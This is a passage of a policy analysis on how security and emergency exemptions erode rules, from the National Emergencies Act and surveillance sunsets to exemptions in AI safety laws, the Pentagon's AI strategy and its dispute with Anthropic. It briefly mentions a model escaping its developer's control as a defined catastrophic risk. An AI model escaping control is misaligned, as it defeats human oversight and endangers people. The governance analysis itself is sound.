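In 1973 a Senate investigation found that four declared emergencies had never ended. GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act* lists them as the banking crisis of 1933, the Korean War in 1950, a postal strike in 1970 and inflation in 1971. By one count, as many as 500 legal provisions depended on a declared emergency, so a president could use the 1933 banking emergency to justify something unrelated.

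The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on those old declarations, after a two-year delay. For new emergencies, the president must name the laws he intends to use, and each emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. The act required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and allowed it to end one by a majority vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

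That last check lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must send such a step to the president, who can veto it. If the president wants to keep an emergency in place, its opponents now need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end it (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists nearly fifty national emergencies still in force in June 2026. Six date from before 2000. The oldest, which President Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis, is 47 years old. The total has grown since February 2019, when Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported 30 in force and 21 that had ended.

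The Brennan Center's list shows how differently emergencies can end:

| Emergency | Declared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government property | November 1979 | In force; presidents renew it every year |
| Attacks of 11 September | September 2001 | In force; presidents renew it every year |
| Iraqi development fund | May 2003 | In force, though President Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 |
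| Wage rules after Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | President Bush revoked it after eight weeks |
| H1N1 influenza | October 2009 | It lapsed because nobody renewed it |
| Border with Mexico | February 2019 | President Biden ended it in January 2021; President Trump reinstated it in January 2025 |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 |

Congress has ended only one emergency, COVID-19, and Biden signed that resolution when he already planned to end the emergency the following month. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The yearly expiry date has also done little to end emergencies, because a president can renew one with a short notice. The Brennan Center notes that one Iran emergency technically lapsed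 for two months in 2018 because it was renewed late. Presidents have continued to renew it since.

These figures support Higgs, but less strongly than they seem to. Most of the emergencies still in force are used to block the property of foreign governments, officials or criminals, which the sanctions law allows only under a declared emergency. Many would probably continue under another name if Congress changed the law.

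The Katrina emergency is more relevant here because it involved a domestic law. Bush suspended the Davis-Bacon Act, which requires contractors on federal construction projects to pay locally prevailing wages. Unions and some Republicans objected, and Representative George Miller introduced a resolution under the National Emergencies Act that would have forced a House vote. Bush restored the requirement before the House voted. The exemption was probably so short partly because construction workers and their unions could put pressure on members of Congress in a way that the targets of foreign sanctions cannot.

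Presidents now declare emergencies more often. They averaged about seven per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine between 20 January and 30 July 2025. One, the energy emergency, let him waive spending conditions in the Defense Production Act. He renewed that emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Diamond thinks earlier presidents mostly avoided using emergency powers for ordinary domestic policy. If so, the National Emergencies Act had this weakness from 1983, but political custom hid it.

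### When surveillance powers expire

When a surveillance power has an expiry date, the government must win a vote in Congress to keep it. The 2001 Patriot Act included one such power, section 215, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of most American phone calls, including who called whom and for how long, but not what they said.

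Congress renewed section 215 several times while the programme was secret. Its expiry date began to matter after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the collection in June 2013. An independent federal board then reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The section expired on 1 June, after the Senate failed to agree on an extension.

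The next day Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which restored most of the power but banned bulk collection. After a transition, the NSA stopped collecting the records in bulk that November. It could still get records from phone companies with a court order, but it stopped using that system by 2019 after technical errors. Section 215's expanded powers expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them.

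The expiry date helped end bulk collection, but the leak, the board and the court had also weakened the case for it. Because of the expiry date, supporters could not keep the programme just by blocking a bill. They needed votes, and opponents could ask for a ban in return.

#### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar history. Congress passed it in 2008 to let agencies obtain from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect what Americans write or say to those foreigners, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collected communications without a warrant.

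In April 2024 Congress renewed FISA Section 702 for two years and wrote limits on FBI searches into law. Searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The new law can explain only part of the drop, because the FBI had tightened its own procedures earlier and the number fell by about half in 2023.

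Congress later extended Section 702 to 12 June 2026, then let it lapse for the first time since 2008 (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). The security case for renewal was strong. The government said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on Section 702 collection (Michigan Public, 2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security" (quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, 2026).

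The lapse of Section 702 is weaker evidence that expiry dates work than it first appears. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that many Democrats turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official with no background in intelligence, to lead the intelligence agencies. Without that appointment, Congress might well have renewed Section 702 on time.

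Collection also continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Companies must still obey the government's directives, and they are still protected from lawsuits. After the last order expires, probably on 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

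Officials might also look for a replacement with fewer controls. In June two Republican committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would not need a vote in Congress.

By early December Congress had not restored section 702. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others demanded a warrant for searches of Americans' messages (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Some supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups objected because members would find it hard to vote against the surveillance power without also voting against military funding.

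### The Energy Mobilization Board

Congress has also refused to create an exemption. In July 1979, after the Iranian revolution had disrupted oil supplies and drivers were queuing for petrol, Carter proposed an Energy Mobilization Board, which he compared to the War Production Board. The new board would have selected important energy projects, such as pipelines and synthetic fuel plants, and set deadlines for federal, state and local permit decisions.

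The House and Senate easily passed different versions that autumn. They disagreed mainly over how far the board could go beyond setting deadlines. In 1980 their negotiators agreed on a version that would have let the board propose waiving federal laws that hindered a project. The president and Congress would have had to approve any waiver.

On 27 June 1980 the House voted 232 to 131 to send the compromise back to the negotiators, which killed it. Environmental groups had opposed the waivers, and state and local officials feared that the federal government would override their decisions about land and water. Most Republicans voted against the compromise. Some disliked the new federal agency, and few wanted to give Carter a victory months before an election.

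Members still believed there was an energy emergency. Three days later Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which committed billions of dollars to synthetic fuels. Congress was willing to spend money on energy security but not to let the board set aside environmental and local law.

Congress did sometimes limit environmental law in that decade. In November 1973, weeks after the Arab oil embargo began, it blocked further lawsuits under the main environmental review law against the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. That exemption covered one project in one state, whereas the board could have affected projects almost anywhere, so officials in many states had a reason to oppose it.

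In 2005 Congress gave the homeland security secretary an even broader power to waive laws, but only for building barriers near the border. Supporters attached the power to a bill funding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The geographic limit and the link to war funding made it much harder to build a coalition like the one that had defeated Carter's board.

### Which designs kept rules in force

The list below ranks nine designs by the strength of the evidence that they kept a rule in force, starting with the strongest. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody assigned these designs at random. Congress tends to give strong protections to rules that already have strong supporters, who might have saved the rules anyway. Most laws also combine several designs, so it is difficult to tell which ones mattered.

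#### Rules the security agency finds useful

Officials have a reason to keep a rule in an emergency if it helps them do their own work. The best example is the return of limits on working hours in British munitions factories during the First World War. Vernon's output figures supported those limits, and no other design on this list has similar measurements to support it. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a longer-lasting example.

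The best counterexample is the lapsed training certifications on Navy destroyers based in Japan. Trained crews were plainly useful to the Navy, but the harm from poor training would come later. The design also doesn't protect people when keeping them safe would require the agency to give something up. The British case is also harder to interpret because the munitions committee cared about workers' health as well as output.

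#### Expiry dates

An expiry date should force someone to decide again whether an exemption is still necessary. Expiry dates worked best against bulk phone-record collection in 2015 and worst at Groom Lake and under the National Emergencies Act, where a president only had to sign a renewal. Who must renew the power probably matters more than how often. A one-year limit that the president can renew alone is weaker than a four-year limit that only a new law can extend.

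More cases support this design than any other, but other events usually helped end the exemptions. New York's labour dispensations ended with the war, and a leak had exposed the phone-record programme. Congress can also renew a power almost automatically, as it has usually done with the Defense Production Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would set a limit that falls between these two types. Under the text introduced in February, the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for up to a year. He could then extend the control by up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that national defence requires it. Congress would not have to vote on the extension, but he could not keep renewing the control each year.

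#### State enforcement

State officials answer to local voters and do not work for the president, so they have less reason to accept his security claims. New Mexico's settlement with the Department of Energy over the Los Alamos waste accident is the clearest example. State opposition also helped defeat the Energy Mobilization Board and the Pentagon's requests to weaken three pollution laws.

But the federal government can take this power away. After the Supreme Court's 1992 ruling on Fernald, Congress gave states only part of the power they had wanted to fine federal plants. During the pandemic, a Labor Department statement alone discouraged states from closing meat plants.

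Health is the main confounding factor because states mostly enforce rules about pollution and disease, which have strong public support anyway. States are still trying to use the courts. California and a coalition of other states sued over the energy emergency, arguing that it unlawfully speeds up fossil fuel projects (The Fulcrum).

#### Suits by citizens

When a law lets private people sue, enforcement does not depend on an official who may want the exemption. The 1984 ruling on the Y-12 weapons plant is unusually direct evidence of this, because two environmental groups sued and defeated the Energy Department's claim that it was exempt from the waste law. But the groups sued only after a newspaper had obtained the facts.

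The government can also avoid a ruling by repealing the underlying rule, as it did in the coal-plant case. A suit can also fail because of secrecy, as the Groom Lake workers' suit did.

#### A named senior decision-maker

If only the president or a cabinet secretary can grant an exemption, agencies have to persuade one of them, and voters know whom to blame. This seemed to work for decades with the Clean Air Act's exemption for toxic pollutants, which no president used before 2025.

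Congress had not changed who made the decision before Trump used the exemption, so the earlier restraint must have come largely from the presidents themselves, or from the political damage they expected. Requiring the president's signature slows an agency down when the president is reluctant, but does very little when the president also wants the exemption.

The good record of Naval Reactors is poor evidence that requiring a president to sign exemptions works, because the director of Naval Reactors has technical responsibility for the reactors and a president who grants an exemption does not.

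#### Stated criteria

Criteria limit an exemption only if someone can check whether the facts meet them. The law Trump used to call up the National Guard in Oregon in 2025 requires an invasion, a rebellion or an inability to enforce the law with regular forces. Diamond reports that a judge Trump had appointed found his decision "simply untethered to facts" and blocked it. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let a similar deployment in Illinois go ahead while the lawsuit continued.

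The Clean Air Act's test of whether technology is unavailable did not stop the coal exemptions, even though it looks just as specific. No judge ruled on Trump's finding. How well good criteria work therefore depends heavily on whether someone can get a court to apply them in time.

Many emergency laws set no criteria for using the powers they grant. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that a president can use just by declaring an emergency, without showing that the power would help deal with it.

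#### Published reports

A public report can make an exemption harder to defend and can warn Congress before it grants another. In 2008, GAO criticised the Pentagon's requests for further environmental exemptions. Officials later reported that they had made no new requests and thought future ones unlikely. But Congress had already rejected such requests repeatedly, so officials had a good reason to stop asking anyway.

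Required reports on exemptions already in force have had less effect. A president could satisfy the waste law with a three-paragraph message about Groom Lake. The National Emergencies Act requires regular reports on emergency spending, but these have rarely led to action. A report seems most useful when an outside auditor writes it and Congress still has a decision to make.

#### Contract conditions

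The government can make safety a condition of payment without passing an industry-wide law. The best example is the child labour clause of 1918, though nobody seems to have measured how well contractors obeyed it.

An official who can write a condition into a contract can usually remove it. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its outside cybersecurity checks without an act of Congress. Contract terms are useful when legislation is impossible, but an impatient buyer can easily drop them.

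#### Outside regulators

An outside regulator should be able to judge safety without worrying about production targets. The neglect at the nuclear weapons plants is a good reason to want one, but there is little direct evidence that regulators kept rules in force against a security claim. The best example is probably the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress protected its access to plants in 2019, but the board later lost its quorum.

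The Federal Aviation Administration had far more power than the board but failed to move the helicopter route near Washington's main airport. Naval Reactors kept its good record without a civilian regulator.

Both cases complicate the argument for outside regulators but do not refute it. The Navy had strong reasons of its own to prevent a reactor accident, and the aviation agency was responsible for keeping a busy airport running as well as for safety. A fairer test would compare similar military programmes with and without an independent regulator that had enough staff and the power to stop work. The United States has hardly ever given a regulator that power over a weapons programme.

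## What exemptions are already written into AI safety rules?

AI safety law also gives no outside regulator that power over military AI. Most of the rules apply to civilian products, and legislators included security exemptions from the start. Many of these exemptions take effect without an official signing anything. The president had to renew the Groom Lake exemption each year, but a company or agency can often rely on an AI exemption without leaving a public record.

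### Three state laws

In the United States, laws in California, New York and Illinois impose the main binding safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because the developers operate in all three states.

The laws use the same main threshold as Biden's 2023 reporting duty, 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect more than 200 by 2030. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in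 one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
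| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

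New York's legislators dropped the audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts of their law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). None of the laws sets a minimum safety level or lets the state stop a release because a model is dangerous. Each company writes its own framework, but the state can fine a large developer for breaking it.

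#### What companies can withhold

All three laws let a developer remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer makes this decision itself, without an official's approval. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a partial check by letting the auditor see the unredacted documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The company then sends the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and it can still redact the report if state officials ask for access. State officials might therefore learn that a company departed from its framework without learning what it did.

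The redaction clauses cover documents that developers publish. They do not let a company cut facts from the incident reports it sends to the state in confidence. Federal secrecy law would still restrict what the company could disclose in those reports. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report a serious danger to a federal authority, which gives employees on secret projects a place to report such dangers.

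#### Work for the federal government

Each state's law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this among the exemptions that lawmakers added to SB 53 by amendment. No official has to decide that the exclusion applies, and the laws do not specify whether a company's work under a federal contract counts as the government's activity or the company's own.

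The exclusion does not remove every reporting duty, because some incidents are reportable without meeting the definition of catastrophic risk. If a developer lost control of its model during a lawful military operation and someone died, the developer would probably still have to report the incident. But if the model worked as intended in that operation and contributed to many deaths, the developer might not have to report them.

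California has a second and potentially broader exemption. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose the Pentagon buys a model under a contract that forbids the company to tell anyone else about accidents. The company could not obey both the contract and California's reporting rule, so the reporting rule would not apply. The exemption covers the whole law, including whistleblower protection.

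The word "strictly" should stop a company from claiming the exemption when a contract merely makes compliance inconvenient. But the two parties that write the contract might both want the exemption. They do not have to show that the conflicting term serves national security, or tell California about the term.

The Illinois law has no such clause, and neither does the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act. A company in either state would have to argue that federal law displaces the state duty, which is called preemption. It might win, but it would need to identify the federal law and could have to defend its argument in court.

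### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services.

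The exclusion has a constitutional basis, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU therefore could not simply regulate their intelligence services as it regulates employers. But the Act does not require a country that uses the exclusion to adopt substitute safety rules.

The difficulty is that many systems have both civilian and military users. The Act's introductory recitals, which guide courts but do not bind on their own, deal with three situations:

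- A company sells image-recognition software to both a fire service and an army. The company must comply with the Act, though the army's own use remains outside it.
- An army buys a system built only for military use, and the police later borrow it for ordinary crime. The police must then make sure that it complies.
- An intelligence service takes a civilian product and uses it for national security. That use is outside the Act, even if nobody has modified the product.

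The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a company cannot escape the Act by selling one copy of a civilian product to an army. The limit also has a disadvantage for armed forces, since suppliers of commercial software must meet civilian requirements even when a defence ministry is one of their main customers.

Frontier developers benefit less from the exclusion than makers of specialised military software, because Article 2 excludes AI *systems*, while the testing and reporting duties described above apply to general-purpose *models*. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and armies still has to meet those duties. It is less clear whether they apply to a model built only for a defence ministry.

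The hardest cases involve police and border agencies, whose work can include both ordinary law enforcement and counter-terrorism. The Act does not define national security or require an agency to notify a regulator when it relies on the exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 surveillance case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. A court could apply similar reasoning to AI, but someone would first have to find out about the system and bring a case.

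#### The emergency authorisation

The Act's emergency waiver is much more demanding. High-risk systems normally have to pass a conformity assessment before anyone uses them, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a particular system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life.

The regulator can grant the waiver only after concluding that the system meets the substantive requirements, so the waiver postpones paperwork more than it lowers the safety standard. It lasts only while the assessment continues. The regulator must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an urgent case, the police can start using a system and request the waiver afterwards, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

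### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires countries that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities remain consistent with international law, including human rights law. "Related to" is broader than the EU's "exclusively", and could cover a system that serves both spies and civilian officials. Each government decides for itself whether to use this exemption, with no deadline for deciding and no duty to report that it has done so.

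The condition about human rights law mostly repeats duties countries already have. People in Council of Europe member states can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights under a separate treaty. Non-members such as the United States are not subject to that court.

### American federal agencies

The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

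An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on an assessment of the system's risks, that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer reports the waiver to the budget office, and the agency publishes a summary. This leaves a better record than many environmental exemptions do. But the "unacceptable impediment" test does not mention security, and the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

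The memorandum does not cover national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems used for intelligence, commanding troops and operating weapons, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. The same model could therefore need testing and an appeals process in a benefits office but not in a targeting unit. The Biden White House issued a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. That framework also let chief AI officers waive safeguards.

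Congress has since added some duties by statute. The December 2025 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems and the intelligence agencies to set testing standards, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The Pentagon will write the framework it uses to assess itself. In its AI strategy, it accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" because it considers them smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles that slow AI down. Kraus thinks the assessments may put less weight on safety than the statute suggests.

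#### Autonomous weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban the weapons.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some types from this review, including certain human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks such as missile salvoes.

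The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or set an end date for a waiver. The legal review still applies, so lawyers must examine whether the weapon complies with the law of war.

The directive sets no date for completing a review skipped under the urgency waiver, so a weapon could remain in service for years without one. That is harder to defend than skipping a review that would take months when troops face a new kind of drone. Congress has strengthened its oversight through the December 2025 act, which Kraus reports gives it more access to the department's legal analysis. The directive is departmental policy, so the secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

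### Comparing the exemptions

| Exemption | Who decides | Finding required | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: redactions | The developer | Necessary to protect national security | No limit | State attorney general, by suing; auditors in Illinois |
| State laws: federal activity | Nobody in advance | None, but the activity must be lawful | No limit | Courts, if the state sues |
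| California: federal contracts | The federal body and the developer, through their contract | None, but there must be a strict conflict | As long as the conflict | Courts, if the state sues |
| EU: military and security use | Nobody in advance | None, but the purpose must be exclusive | As long as the purpose | Regulators and courts, if they learn of it |
| EU: emergency authorisation | National regulator | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | Until the assessment is finished | The Commission and other member states |
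| Council of Europe: national security | Each government | None, but the activity must relate to security | No limit | No special procedure |
| US agencies: waiver | Chief AI officer | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment | No fixed limit | White House budget office; public summary |
| Autonomous weapons: waiver | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | No fixed limit | Defense Department lawyers, on legality; Congress, through oversight |

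Only the EU's emergency authorisation has a stated test, an end point, an outside check and a named decision-maker outside the organisation that wants the exemption. But it applies only to civilian uses covered by the AI Act, so it does not limit the military exclusion.

It is a bigger problem that no one is assigned to decide whether the exemption applies than that it has no end date. A one-year limit on California's contract clause would do little if the state did not know which contracts the clause covered. The state could require developers to notify it confidentially when a contract conflicts with the law. This would reveal less than publishing the contract and would give the attorney general something to investigate.

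### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress?

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards.

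Hashim and colleagues' comparison lists who could block a model, but no separate power to excuse one on security grounds. An official could still excuse a model informally by choosing not to block it. This would be more visible under the MONITOR Act, because someone would have to approve the release. Under a blocking power like the SAFE AI Act's, the commerce secretary could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. In either case, the decision would rest with the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss.

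An earlier version of Trahan's bill, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, gave the power to more officials. It would have let a state or federal attorney general go to court if an independent evaluator found a model too dangerous to release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. A president who wanted the model released could not have controlled every state attorney general. The July version also allowed developers to redact their transparency reports for national security, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

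A House bill introduced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also preempt state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Preemption could remove the state reporting duties as well as their exemptions, so if the federal government excused a company, fewer other rules would still apply to it.

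Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban gives officials less discretion than licensing, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers.

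## How has the race with China changed AI rules so far?

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so most changes to federal AI rules have come from presidential orders and Pentagon policy. Since January 2025, officials have defended many of these changes by arguing that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals, above all China. This argument has worked well against rules that the president or the defense secretary could change alone, but much less well against state laws, which neither can repeal.

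### The argument in federal policy

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed a replacement. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the new order revoked earlier policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also objected to "engineered social agendas" in AI, so rivalry was not his only reason. But the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum still required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it.

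Vice President JD Vance made the argument abroad in February 2025, telling a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July, describes itself as "our roadmap to victory". At the launch, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the three orders he signed that day, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI.

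The plan contained more than ninety proposed federal actions and treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. It described AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But it called for research on controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. None of the proposals had legal effect until an agency turned it into a rule, a grant or a contract.

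### The campaign against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China moved ahead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opponents argued that it would endanger children online, according to K-12 Dive. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had also objected. The defeat resembles that of Carter's Energy Mobilization Board, under which officials in many states also stood to lose authority.

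Supporters tried again that autumn, hoping to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress. In an order on a national framework for AI, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that excessive state regulation stood in the way of winning it. He used four main methods:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
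- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.
- White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, while leaving states free to protect children and to set terms for their own purchases.

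A president cannot cancel a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore bound federal agencies and left state laws in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois enacted the strictest of the three in July.

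The threat of lawsuits and lost money may still have discouraged other states from legislating. Bills that legislators never introduced leave little evidence, so the order probably had more effect than the survival of three laws suggests.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Pete Hegseth faced fewer obstacles inside his own department. On 9 January 2026, he issued its AI strategy as a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race with no end in sight and concluded that "speed wins". He told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to remove obstacles in areas including testing, certification and contracting.

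The department does this mainly through the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the undersecretary for research and engineering and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. For example, if a project leader wants to give troops an AI system that has not finished its testing, the board can waive the remaining tests unless Congress requires them. In that case, the board must leave the tests in place but can take the delay to senior officials for quick resolution.

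The memorandum does not require a finding before a waiver, set an end date or tell the board to publish its decisions. As worded, the waiver power could apply to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but not to the assessments of major AI systems that Congress ordered in December 2025. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said the department would now treat barriers in testing as operational risks, Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

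Two other instructions affect companies directly. Officials must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and must make this a primary criterion when they buy AI. That leaves little time to test a model for military use. Officials also had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, so suppliers could not forbid a use that the law allows.

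There is a reasonable case for moving faster. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) reports that the undersecretary, Emil Michael, argues the department has historically used too little AI. Some of the obstacles are also hard to defend on safety grounds. Defense One (2026) notes that the moves to share data and open up system designs are generally seen as good for start-ups. But a safety test and a redundant form are both "non-statutory requirements", and the memorandum gives the board no criteria for telling them apart.

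### The Anthropic dispute

The "any lawful use" clause conflicted with the Pentagon's existing contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon had originally accepted Anthropic's ban on using its AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote surveillance law.

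On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and warned that he might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work too.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic refused, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. Congress, the president and the courts set the limits on military action, and a company's executives answer to none of the people affected. A commander also needs to know that software will work during an attack, without a dispute over whether the maker's policy covers the situation, and a rival's armed forces would not face such a refusal from a supplier.

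These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but weaker reasons to force Anthropic to sell or to punish it, because other companies were willing to provide AI on the Pentagon's terms. "Any lawful use" also protects the public only as far as the law does. Congress has passed no general statute on autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary can change the department's own directive on them. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules, not the Pentagon or a company.

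#### Access or retraining

How much the Defense Production Act could help Hegseth depended on what he demanded. Priority access to the service Anthropic already sold would have been easy to justify, but nobody was disputing that access. Rozenshtein distinguishes between two harder demands.

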